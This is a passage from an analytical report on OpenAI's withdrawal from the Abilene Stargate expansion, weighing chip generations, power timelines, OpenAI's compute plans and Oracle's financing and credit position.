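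These reports all rely on unnamed sources, who may be the same few people. But the date fits Crusoe's later statement, on March 27, that it expected to turn on power to the first of Microsoft's buildings in mid-2027, about 15 months after OpenAI's withdrawal became public. Chips still have to be installed after that. At the original campus, Oracle delivered the first racks to building 1 in June 2025, and Epoch AI does not count the building as fully operational until late September. Based on completion dates in a regulatory filing, Epoch AI expects the two buildings at the expansion site to start operating on September 17 and November 11, 2027.

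"About a year" was therefore optimistic if it meant working computers. Crusoe may have had a faster schedule for OpenAI than for Microsoft, but there is some reason to doubt it. The original campus draws mainly on the regional grid and keeps its gas plant as a backup, according to Oracle in O'Brien's report. Crusoe is building a 900 MW power plant on the site for Microsoft. If Microsoft must wait until mid-2027 even with a dedicated plant, OpenAI would probably have waited about as long.

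### Why OpenAI would care about the generation

A data center can use only as much power as the grid and its own plants supply, so its operator cannot make up for older chips by installing more of them. Any power used by Blackwell chips is unavailable for the newer Rubin chips.

Long contracts make this problem worse. OpenAI's largest agreement with Oracle covers five years. If Oracle had sold the expansion on similar terms from mid-2027, OpenAI would have paid for Blackwell chips until mid-2032, seven years after the first Blackwell racks reached Abilene. By then its competitors could be several generations ahead. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia planned to ship Rubin in the second half of 2026, an "Ultra" version in 2027 and another generation, Feynman, in 2028. OpenAI could move less demanding tasks to the older chips, but it would want to pay much less for them.

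Oracle's lease on the original buildings runs for 15 years, long enough to replace the chips at least once, whereas OpenAI pays to use particular machines for a shorter period. So a site could suit Oracle even if OpenAI did not want the first computers Oracle planned to install there.

Oracle's assurance on March 10 that its data centers can house several generations of hardware fits this interest, but it doesn't show which chips Oracle had offered OpenAI in Abilene, or on what terms. Replacing the chips early would be expensive, since computing hardware accounts for about 70% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first two buildings. OpenAI's public explanation, a post by Sachin Katti about choosing other locations, didn't mention chips or power.

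### Blackwell and Rubin on the same power

Epoch AI's estimates for the two Abilene sites show how much the choice of chip matters. The original campus uses Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, and Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft's site will use Rubin chips.

| | Original campus | Expansion site (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Blackwell | Rubin |
| IT power | 824 MW | 672 MW |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 1,019,000 | 1,481,000 |
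| Capacity per MW | about 1,240 | about 2,200 |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Cost per MW | about $38 million | about $38 million |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $30,600 | about $17,200 |

Rubin chips provide about 1.8 times as much computing power per megawatt as Blackwell chips. If the 600 MW that OpenAI considered was IT power, it would have supported about 740,000 H100-equivalents with Blackwell and 1.32 million with Rubin. The difference, 580,000, is more than half the capacity of the original campus.

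The 44% lower cost of computing with Rubin in the last row of the table follows from the assumption about chips and is not separate evidence about what Rubin costs. Epoch AI's cost per megawatt is nearly identical at the two sites, so the site assumed to have more computing per megawatt must also have cheaper computing.

Nvidia could charge more for Rubin and keep some of that saving. Epoch AI's estimate for the first two buildings comes to about $26 million per megawatt for computing hardware and $12 million for everything else. If the other costs stayed the same, Rubin hardware would have to cost a little over twice as much per megawatt before its computing became as expensive as Blackwell's. OpenAI would probably still gain from waiting, but by less than the table suggests.

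Tom's Hardware gives much larger ratios. It puts Rubin's cost per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) at about a tenth of Blackwell's, and its performance in running models at five times Blackwell's. It also says that training a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the model processes each token, takes a quarter as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips.

These ratios can't be compared directly with the 1.8, which is based on Epoch AI's count of 8-bit operations per second. That count leaves out gains from faster memory, better links between chips and arithmetic below 8-bit precision, all of which can make a model cheaper to run. But a ratio for one kind of model under favorable conditions will overstate the benefit across everything OpenAI does. The real advantage is probably between the two sets of figures, and even the lower set is large enough to make OpenAI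 reluctant to sign a long contract for Blackwell in 2027.

### The objection from Microsoft's use of the site

If power was going to reach the expansion site in mid-2027, Oracle could have installed Rubin chips there from the start, because Rubin was due to ship in the second half of 2026. Chips are among the last things to go into a data center. At the original campus, land clearing for the first two buildings began in May 2024, and the first racks came more than a year later. Tom's Hardware correctly argues that installing Blackwell at a site whose power arrives after Rubin ships would mean paying for hardware that is outdated before the buildings open, but this matters only if the buildings would have held Blackwell.

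Epoch AI expects this to happen for Microsoft. Its projection is based partly on which chips should be available at the time, not on a disclosure by Microsoft. But Crusoe's announcement supports it, because Crusoe wrote that it had engineered the campus for "next-generation AI silicon" and the rack densities those chips require. In March 2026 that meant Rubin or later. Microsoft was also looking for Rubin capacity elsewhere. Nscale (2026), a data center company, announced on March 17 that Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 GW of Rubin systems in West Virginia.

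The delay did not put off other companies either. The Information reported that Oracle still planned to expand the site for a different AI customer after OpenAI declined, and that by March 11 Microsoft was in advanced talks for it and Meta was in talks too. Equipping and running the site would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. These companies could also see Nvidia's schedule, and they evidently still thought a site with power in 2027 was worth having. OpenAI's reason for declining must therefore involve something particular to OpenAI or to the offer it received.

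This also weakens analyst Ben Pouladine's view that OpenAI was showing discipline by refusing Blackwell chips that it would immediately want to upgrade. TBPN Digest's *Oracle and OpenAI drop Stargate expansion lease* (2026) reported his view, but it is not a reliable account of the episode, since it also reported that Meta had taken the lease. Pouladine's argument is sensible if Oracle was offering only Blackwell. If OpenAI could have had Rubin in the same buildings, it did not need to give up the site to avoid buying old chips.

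OpenAI already knew in September 2025 that Rubin was coming. That month, it signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 GW of what Tom's Hardware calls "Rubin-class" systems, and it publicly described the Abilene expansion as a possibility. The chip schedule alone therefore can't explain why OpenAI's needs changed over the following months. The expected power date may have slipped, or OpenAI may have changed its mind about where to put the new chips.

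Nvidia was planning a new chip, or a major new version of one, every year, and Epoch AI estimates that buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to operation. At that pace, almost any data center started today will open after a newer chip has arrived. If that were enough to reject a site, OpenAI would have had to reject its other new sites as well.

### What could still explain the refusal

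Crusoe may have designed the extra buildings for Blackwell. The Decoder and TBPN Digest wrote that OpenAI had passed on six buildings, but Crusoe is building two for Microsoft, with 336 MW each. Six more buildings of the original 103 MW design would have 618 MW of IT power, close to the 600 MW that OpenAI had announced. Crusoe may have offered Oracle and OpenAI six copies of its existing buildings, then redesigned the project for a tenant that wanted denser racks.

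That is speculative. Crusoe also had six buildings left to finish on the original campus in March, so reporters or their sources may have mixed up the two projects. And a Blackwell design would have been fairly easy to change. Epoch AI's timeline shows only land clearing at the expansion site in mid-January, so Crusoe had no finished building to convert. Nvidia also seems to have thought the choice of chips was still open. Tom's Hardware, relaying Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and approached Meta about the site to keep out competing chips from AMD. However, a redesign would have taken time and could have delayed the site further.

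A price based on Blackwell would have been harder to change. Oracle has to recover the cost of its chips from what OpenAI pays over the contract. If it had already ordered Blackwell chips for the expansion, or arranged loans that assumed it would use them, switching to Rubin would have meant renegotiating with its suppliers and lenders as well as with OpenAI. This could explain why talks might drag on over both financing and changing needs. But no one has reported the price Oracle offered or any chip order for the site, so this explanation can't be tested.

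The press reports better support the idea that OpenAI wanted its newest chips together somewhere else. According to Malik's summary, CNBC reported that OpenAI hoped to have more next-generation chips "in larger clusters elsewhere" by the time the power arrived. Shopifreaks' *Microsoft and Meta Are in Talks to Lease Oracle's Abandoned Data Center* (2026), which summarizes The Information's report on the talks with Microsoft, says OpenAI preferred new clusters of Rubin chips at a different location. The Decoder also says the Rubin chips would go to another data center.

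Putting chips of the same kind on one campus has a technical advantage. When a company trains a large model, it divides the work among many thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Slower chips can hold up faster ones, and connections between distant sites are slower than connections within a campus. Putting Rubin chips next to the Blackwell campus in Abilene would give OpenAI two large groups of different chips, while adding the same 600 MW to a Rubin campus would give it one larger group of the same kind. For example, a Rubin campus with 1 GW of IT power would grow from about 2.2 million H100-equivalents to about 3.5 million.

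The advantage is smaller than it may seem, though. With Rubin chips, the Abilene expansion would have had more computing capacity than the entire original campus, which OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also needs a lot of computing power to answer users' requests, and it can spread that work across many sites with different chips. A preference for one big Rubin cluster would therefore matter most if OpenAI wanted the 600 MW for training, but none of the reports specified what the power was for.

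Even so, the power delay could plausibly have mattered in this version. Abilene's main attraction might have been speed, because Crusoe already had workers and power equipment there and could perhaps have provided more Blackwell capacity before Rubin was widely available. That advantage disappeared once the power was delayed until 2027. OpenAI then had to compare Abilene with its other sites for Rubin, and it could reasonably have preferred one where it planned a larger cluster. This is an inference, but it fits the reports and does not wrongly assume that a late building must contain old chips.

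OpenAI could also have expected Rubin sooner at another site. Reuters' source had said in March that the 600 MW would go to a campus already under construction, which might open before the middle of 2027. However, *Oracle Stock Draws Investor Attention After Buildout Of Some Data Centers* (Jain, 2026) relayed a report that Oracle had pushed some of its data centers for OpenAI back to 2028. If the capacity went to one of those, OpenAI would get it later than in Abilene, although possibly with newer chips. Neither Katti nor Reuters' source named the campus, so outsiders cannot compare its opening date with Abilene's.

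## Was OpenAI reducing the computing power it planned to use?

OpenAI was probably not reducing the computing power it planned to use. It gave investors a much lower spending figure two weeks before the Abilene report, but most of the apparent cut comes from comparing figures that cover different periods. Its target was still 30 GW, and it agreed to use about 2 GW of Amazon's capacity at around the time it declined 600 MW in Abilene. Turning down the expansion did delay OpenAI, because the largest sites it has added since will not start to open until 2028, whereas the expansion site should be running by the end of 2027.

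### The case that OpenAI was cutting back

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, which would pay for roughly 30 GW of data centers. The total included deals with Oracle and with the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, according to an Axios story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend*. Altman called this a starting point and hoped OpenAI would eventually be able to build a gigawatt every week.

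*OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, 57% less than the earlier figure. The story came out on February 20, two weeks before Bloomberg's report on Abilene. By the end of April, OpenAI had also paused a project in the UK because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The smaller budget and the pullbacks from projects in three countries make it look very much as if OpenAI wanted less computing power.

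OpenAI could also have shrunk the older plan without breaking many contracts. Its agreement with Nvidia for at least 10 GW, about a third of Altman's total, was only a letter of intent. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company commits capital in stages as demand appears. If OpenAI followed that rule, a smaller commitment would suggest that it expected less demand.

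Some people had doubted the plans from the start. When OpenAI's deals reached about $1 trillion, the analyst Gil Luria of DA Davidson told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. The $600 billion figure seemed to prove the doubters right. Futurism pointed out in April that it was less than half of what OpenAI had originally promised.

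Luria doubted that OpenAI could pay for the capacity, but a company can lack the money for capacity it needs to meet growing demand from its customers. Futurism did address the size of the plan, but it compared the two totals as if they covered the same years.

### Comparing $1.4 trillion with $600 billion

In November 2025 Altman described the larger figure as commitments of "about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). That period runs to late 2033, three years after the $600 billion plan ends. A fair comparison would use only the part of the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI expected to spend by the end of 2030. Altman did not give that number, which depends on how quickly spending would have risen.

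Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2026 computing commitment at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The table shows three simple ways to spread $1.4 trillion over the eight years from 2026 to 2033.

| Pattern of spending | Total for 2026–2030 | How $600 billion compares |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount every year | $875 billion | 31% lower |
| $50 billion in 2026, then the same dollar increase each year | $607 billion | 1% lower |
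| $50 billion in 2026, then the same percentage increase each year | $492 billion | 22% higher |

The first row is the least realistic, because it would have required OpenAI to spend $175 billion in 2026, three and a half times what it committed. The other two rows show little or no cut. A real reduction of up to a third is still possible, and it would be large, since the missing $275 billion would have bought almost 6 GW at the average cost implied by Altman's figures. But these numbers don't support a cut of more than half.

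The two totals may also measure different things. Altman's figures work out to about $47 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, close to the $50 billion that OpenAI executives gave, according to The Decoder. Oracle and other partners pay much of that cost upfront and recover it from OpenAI over many years. If the $1.4 trillion was the full cost of the data centers and the $600 billion was OpenAI's own payments through 2030, the second total would be lower even for the same data centers.

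OpenAI's revenue forecast did not fall along with the spending figure. The same person told Ghaffary that OpenAI expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, up from just over $20 billion (annualized) in 2025. In November, Altman had predicted "hundreds of billion" by 2030. These forecasts reflect the company's hopes, but if weaker demand had led OpenAI to lower its spending plan, it would probably have lowered its revenue forecast too.

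### New contracts in the same weeks

The timing of OpenAI's Amazon contract is the best evidence against a cut. OpenAI already had a $38 billion agreement to use Amazon's cloud, and the two companies enlarged it by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI committed to use about 2 GW of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Expands AWS Pact by $100B* (2026) is dated February 27, one week after the $600 billion story and one week before the Abilene report. According to The Information, OpenAI declined the Abilene expansion several weeks before that report. OpenAI was therefore turning down 600 MW in Texas at about the same time as it was agreeing to use more than three times as much from Amazon.

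Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI as part of the deal, so OpenAI may have promised to buy more from Amazon than it would have otherwise. Still, a company that expected to have too much computing power would be taking a large risk by promising to use another 2 GW.

On April 29, OpenAI announced that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. It had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). That period began in late January, so it covers both the Amazon contract and the withdrawal from Abilene. Amazon accounts for 2 GW. The other gigawatt or so, which OpenAI did not identify, could include the capacity that Sachin Katti had said would go to other locations.

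The 10 GW refers to signed contracts, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained, and only a fraction of it was running. It is an imperfect test of whether OpenAI cut its plans, because no lease was ever signed for the Abilene expansion, so dropping it could not reduce the total. However, the total shows that OpenAI was signing new contracts much faster than it was giving up possible ones.

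### The target of 30 GW

Earlier in April, OpenAI had sent its investors a memo that forecast 30 GW by 2030. Altman had linked the same capacity to the $1.4 trillion, but the memo added a date, which falls within the period of the $600 billion plan. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI also expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year.

A budget of $600 billion could be enough for 30 GW. It comes to only $20 billion per gigawatt, less than half the usual cost, but OpenAI mostly rents its computers and would pay for capacity that opens in 2030 mainly after 2030. If its capacity grows by the same percentage each year, from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, it would use about 51 gigawatt-years (one gigawatt-year is 1 GW for a year). The Oracle agreement of July 2025, at $300 billion for 4.5 GW over five years, costs about $13 billion per gigawatt-year.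 The addition to the Amazon contract costs about $6 billion per gigawatt-year, if all of the $100 billion pays for the 2 GW. At these prices, OpenAI would spend between $320 billion and $680 billion by the end of 2030, so the smaller budget doesn't require a smaller target.

The calculation is rough, and faster growth in the first two years would make the bill considerably higher. There are also reasons to doubt the target itself. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it wrote the memo to persuade investors that it had a lead over Anthropic. According to the memo, as quoted in taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI had identified over 8 GW so far, far less than the 30 GW it was "planning".

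The short-term forecast of 10 GW running by April 2027 looks especially ambitious. According to figures that Epoch AI compiled from OpenAI's disclosures, OpenAI grew from about 0.2 GW in December 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW the year after that. Another tripling would bring it to less than 6 GW at the end of 2026, so to meet the forecast it would have to grow faster than it ever had. OpenAI could therefore fall far short of the forecast without having reduced the amount of computing power it wanted.

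### The other Stargate sites

After the Abilene expansion was dropped, Epoch AI still counted seven US sites in April. Their planned facility power totals about 9.6 GW.

| Site | Planned facility power | Progress in April 2026 | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (original campus) | 1.2 GW | Partly running | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roofing the first of 10 buildings | Q4 2028 |
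| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roof on the first building | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared | Unknown |

The Shackelford site is about 20 km from the Abilene campus, so OpenAI stayed in the area. Epoch AI estimated that the seven sites together could hold the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips, about as much AI computing power as existed in the world at the end of 2025. Microsoft's site, on the land OpenAI gave up, has 900 MW of facility power, equal to a little over 9% of the total for the seven.

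This list shows how much OpenAI still had, but not whether it replaced what it gave up. Builders had started work on all of these sites by the end of March, and on most of them in 2025, so the list would look the same if OpenAI had canceled 600 MW and moved nothing.

A later increase at one of the sites would be better evidence. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected about 5.1 million H100-equivalents for that campus, up from 4.6 million in April. But the difference equals only about 230 MW of IT power at the efficiency Epoch AI expects for Rubin chips, and it may just reflect new assumptions about the chips, so it doesn't show where the 600 MW went.

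### Georgia and Ohio

In the summer OpenAI announced two projects much larger than the Abilene expansion. On July 22 it described Project Camellia, a data center in Effingham County, Georgia, that it is designing and developing itself. OpenAI was contracting with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, to be delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to its *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026).

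The Ohio project is larger still. On August 17, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease for about 8 GW of IT power at a former uranium plant in Pike County. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure will support the site. The two figures are consistent, because 10 GW of facility power for 8 GW of IT power is a ratio of 1.25, which is within the usual range.

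Microsoft's 900 MW is 9% of that 10 GW. In Ohio alone, OpenAI leased 8 GW, roughly 12 times the 672 MW of IT power that Microsoft took over in Abilene.

This is strong evidence of what OpenAI wanted in August, but weaker evidence of what it wanted in March, because its view of demand could have changed in those five months. OpenAI also starts paying under the lease only when finished capacity becomes available, and Nvidia has promised to cover some of the losses if OpenAI leaves. OpenAI wrote that development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. A company unsure of its needs might accept such terms to keep its options open.

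A 20-year lease is a strange choice for a company that expects to need less computing power. OpenAI wrote that it based the contract on its long-term training needs and growing demand for its products. It also tripled its computing budget in the year it left Abilene, and it is spending that money on capacity it can use now.

*The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) offers another explanation for turning down individual sites. Friar wrote that having a real choice of providers, chips and contract types lets OpenAI send its demand wherever it gets the most performance for its money. A buyer like this will refuse some offers even while buying more computing power overall. Friar, writing in August, described OpenAI's general policy and did not mention the Abilene expansion, but the policy fits the events of February and March well.

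### The gap in 2027 and 2028

The totals don't account for timing. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's two buildings in Abilene to start operating in September and November 2027. The first 800 MW in Ohio is due in 2028, and power in Georgia also starts that year, so neither project can give OpenAI any computing power in 2027.

OpenAI would lose a modest amount of computing power in 2027. Each building has 336 MW of IT power. On Epoch AI's dates, the first would run for about 15 weeks that year and the second for about seven, together providing as much computing as 140 MW running all year. The loss is larger in 2028, when OpenAI would have had the full 672 MW from January. If Ohio's first phase opens in the middle of that year, OpenAI will have waited about eight months longer than it would have in Abilene.

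That could matter to a company that is short of computing power now. The 600 MW that OpenAI considered was only 2% of its target for 2030 but nearly a third of the capacity it was running at the end of 2025.

Other sites might fill the gap sooner. The developer of the Shackelford campus planned to hand over its first building in late 2026, and filings for Milam County suggested October. But if OpenAI added 600 MW to one of these campuses, the developer would probably build the addition after the buildings already planned, which Epoch AI expects to be finished in late 2028. Amazon might provide capacity earlier because it already runs large data centers. OpenAI may therefore have accepted less capacity for about a year while planning for much more afterward.

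### Contracts and delays since August

OpenAI has not kept its public totals up to date. Its latest figures appear to be more than 10 GW of contracted capacity, announced in April, and 1.9 GW of operating capacity at the end of 2025. Friar's August article lists OpenAI's main suppliers but gives no total. Operating capacity has grown since December, as Abilene alone went from 206 MW to 618 MW of IT power by September 10. Adding Georgia and Ohio to the contracted total would bring it above 20 GW, but that sum mixes IT power with grid power and includes projects that may never reach full size.

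Several of these projects have run into trouble. On August 14, before OpenAI had announced the Ohio lease, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) reported that the Georgia project had hit a problem with the utility. OpenAI had not abandoned the project, since Friar was still using it as a model 11 days later. In September, Oracle warned the companies involved in the New Mexico project that power might arrive late, though it kept its planned start date, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times report. The summary also cites a count of at least 47 large US data center projects that companies had delayed or withdrawn, or that had failed to win approval, in 2026.

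SoftBank may also have given up the Lordstown data center. The evidence is a market news blog headline, *SoftBank pulls the plug on Lordstown’s giant data center dream* (Mark, 2026), which is not enough to treat the site as canceled. The loss would be small, at under 0.3 GW, and the town had already banned future data centers.

Politics could cause longer delays. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections after campaigning for limits on data center construction, and that voters passed dozens of local measures against such projects. OpenAI responded by promising to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need and to use less power when demand on the grid is high. On November 6, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported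 that the company was also discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027.

A lower figure for 2027 would be a real reduction, but it would result from the difficulty of opening data centers and would be weak evidence of how much computing power OpenAI wants. OpenAI was still buying more ten days later. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI had contracted for 457 MW of AMD chips over six years from the cloud company TensorWave. The difficulty of opening data centers also makes the Abilene decision look worse than it did in March, because OpenAI passed up a site that should have power in 2027 and is next to a campus it was already using.

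## Was money the obstacle, and whose money?

Money was probably part of the obstacle. The most likely weak point was the credit of Oracle, which would have signed the lease, but nobody has reported which company refused or over which terms. The financing trouble that Bloomberg's sources mentioned could mean that Oracle was short of money for chips, that OpenAI could not promise enough, or that banks did not want to lend Crusoe more against the same tenant.

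### How the original campus was financed

The developer of a site like Abilene borrows to pay for the buildings, power and cooling. The company that sells the computing power borrows, usually from different lenders, to pay for the chips, which cost more.

The developer's loan depends on Oracle's 15-year lease. *Crusoe*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates the developer's 2024 revenue at $276 million, far too little to support billions of dollars of debt without the lease. Sacra describes Crusoe's leases as "NNN", or triple net, so the tenant also pays property tax, insurance and maintenance. That leaves most of the rent to repay the loan, and the lender mainly worries about whether the tenant will still be paying in ten years.

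At the original campus, JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion loan for the first two buildings and led another of about $7.1 billion for the other six. Sacra puts the total funding at $9.6 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl, which means lenders supplied about two thirds of the money. That total is close to the $15 billion Crusoe announced for the whole venture.

The companies have confirmed only some of these figures. Crusoe announced the size of the venture, and Kirkland & Ellis, Blue Owl's law firm, confirmed the first loan. Coen reports in *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* that JPMorgan, Crusoe and Blue Owl declined to comment when a trade publication asked about the larger loan.

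OpenAI's credit matters only indirectly, because Oracle owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a critique of Oracle's credit ratings, described OpenAI as "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating". Rating agencies give investment-grade ratings to borrowers they consider likely to repay.

### What another 600 MW would have cost

Nobody published a budget for the expansion, but the original campus gives a rough idea of the cost. The venture's $15 billion for the facility comes to about $18 million per megawatt of IT power, and the $40 billion that the Financial Times reported for chips comes to about $49 million. Epoch AI's estimates for the first two buildings are lower, at $12 million per megawatt for the facility and $26 million for chips. At those rates, if the expansion's 600 MW was IT power, Crusoe would have needed $7 billion to $11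 billion for the facility, and Oracle $16 billion to $29 billion for chips.

OpenAI would have paid for the expansion in installments, starting in 2027 at the earliest. At the price in its July 2025 agreement with Oracle, about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, the expansion would have cost $8 billion a year, or $40 billion over five years. So a shortage of cash in early 2026 would not have stopped OpenAI from signing, unless Oracle wanted some of the money in advance.

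### Oracle's position in March

Oracle would have had to find the most money, and it was already borrowing heavily. Its debt had reached $134.6 billion by February 28, up from $92.6 billion nine months earlier, according to Value the Markets' *Oracle Q3 Revenue Surges 22% Amid Strong Cloud Growth*. Oracle's operations brought in $23.5 billion in cash over the previous 12 months, but it spent about twice that on data centers and other capital projects, leaving its free cash flow at minus $24.7 billion.

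Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, estimated Oracle's debt at three to four times its equity. She thought the large cloud companies had very good balance sheets "with the exception of Oracle" (Gerut, 2026, *Oracle blows investors away with 22% 'hyper growth'*). Oracle's shares had fallen about 20% since the start of the year, although they rose nearly 10% after it published its results on March 10.

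Oracle could still raise money. In February it announced a plan to raise up to $50 billion by selling debt and equity. Oracle (2026) wrote in its March results that it raised $30 billion within days and that investors wanted to buy much more than it offered. It also held $38.5 billion in cash at the end of February, according to Quartr's *Oracle (ORCL) Q3 2026 earnings summary*.

But Oracle had told investors it did not expect to issue more bonds in 2026 beyond that plan. Chips for the expansion could have cost the remaining $20 billion or more, and Oracle still had to equip the sites for its 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI. The statement about bonds gave Oracle a reason to be selective, but it did not rule out the expansion, because most of the bill would have come in 2027.

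Oracle was also shifting the cost of chips to some customers. Its backlog, meaning contracted revenue it has not yet earned, grew by $29 billion in the quarter ending in February. Most of the growth came from large AI contracts in which the customer paid for the chips in advance or supplied its own. Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's co-CEO, said this let Oracle keep expanding "without any negative cash flow", according to Gerut.

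If Oracle wanted the same terms in Abilene, OpenAI would have had to find $16 billion to $29 billion for chips before it could use them, instead of paying $8 billion a year for finished computing capacity. That could easily have slowed the talks, and it would have made Oracle's shortage of capital a problem for OpenAI too. No one has reported that Oracle asked for this, and the only basis for the idea is what Oracle was doing with other contracts at the time.

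### The bondholders' lawsuit

Oracle also had a legal reason to be careful about new debt linked to OpenAI. On January 14, bondholders including the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued Oracle over $18 billion of notes it had sold the previous September. They allege that the offering documents hid Oracle's plans to borrow more and its "heavy dependence" on building data centers for OpenAI (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*). Less than two months after selling the notes, Oracle borrowed another $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin that serve its OpenAI contract.

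The bondholders say their notes then began trading at yields typical of companies with lower ratings. A higher yield on existing notes usually means the company must offer a higher rate on new ones. The bondholders are seeking damages, but their claim suggests that Oracle's borrowing costs were already a concern before the Abilene talks ended.

On December 2, Justice Andrew Borrok of the New York State Supreme Court refused to dismiss the case, but he did not decide whether the allegations are true. Ehsan writes that the next stage could bring details of Oracle's contracts with OpenAI into the public record. That stage may reveal less about Abilene, because the case concerns what Oracle told investors in September 2025, months before the expansion talks ended.

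### Oracle's finances since March

| | March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $134.6 billion | About $135 billion, probably before the November bond sale |
| Free cash flow | Minus $24.7 billion over 12 months | Minus $5 billion for June to August |
| Contract backlog | $553 billion | $664 billion |
| S&P credit rating | BBB, two notches above junk | BBB-, one notch above junk |
| Share price in 2026 | Down about 20% | Down 44% by early December, at $107.18 |

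Oracle kept signing contracts after the Abilene talks ended, and its backlog grew by $85 billion from March to May, again mostly through contracts in which customers paid for or supplied the chips. Oracle (2026) reported in June that this hardware was now worth $75 billion across its large AI contracts. Oracle evidently still wanted more AI business, as long as someone else paid for much of the equipment.

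S&P cut Oracle's rating on July 9. The agency expected Oracle to spend about $42 billion more than it brought in during the fiscal year to May 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast (Quirke, 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*). S&P also estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's backlog, and called that relationship a key credit risk.

Oracle's latest results look better, partly because customers paid in advance. Oracle (2026) reported in September that revenue for June to August rose 30% to $19.3 billion and that operations brought in $23 billion in cash. Constellation Research put its capital spending at $28.45 billion, or $17.97 billion after customer prepayments. The prepayments covered about $10.5 billion, and without them Oracle's free cash flow would apparently have been about minus $16 billion. Interest cost Oracle $1.4 billion that quarter, 55% more than a year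 earlier.

Bond investors have become more worried since then. *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reports that Oracle's bonds due in 2055 fell to 77 cents on the dollar in late September, after the company reserved the right to delay rent on its New Mexico project, which was behind schedule. By November 12, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 3% of the insured amount per year, up from under 0.6% a year earlier, Dubitsky writes.

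Oracle then sold both stock and bonds in November, though it had said in June that it did not expect to issue additional debt in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Faisal's *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (2026) gives the total as $20 billion, split about evenly between the two. Oracle announced on November 20 that it had all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract. It expects positive free cash flow in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year (December 2027 to May 2028).

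These figures make it more believable that Oracle's credit was a problem in March, but they are not direct evidence. Oracle's rating was higher then, and investors had just bought $30 billion of its securities. The November sale also shows that Oracle's statements about future borrowing were not firm limits. Oracle could probably have raised the money for Abilene in March if it had wanted the project enough and accepted the cost.

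### OpenAI's ability to pay

OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. The $50 billion it had committed to computing for 2026 was about two and a half times its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. OpenAI, a private company, has not published how much cash it uses, but it clearly depended on investors.

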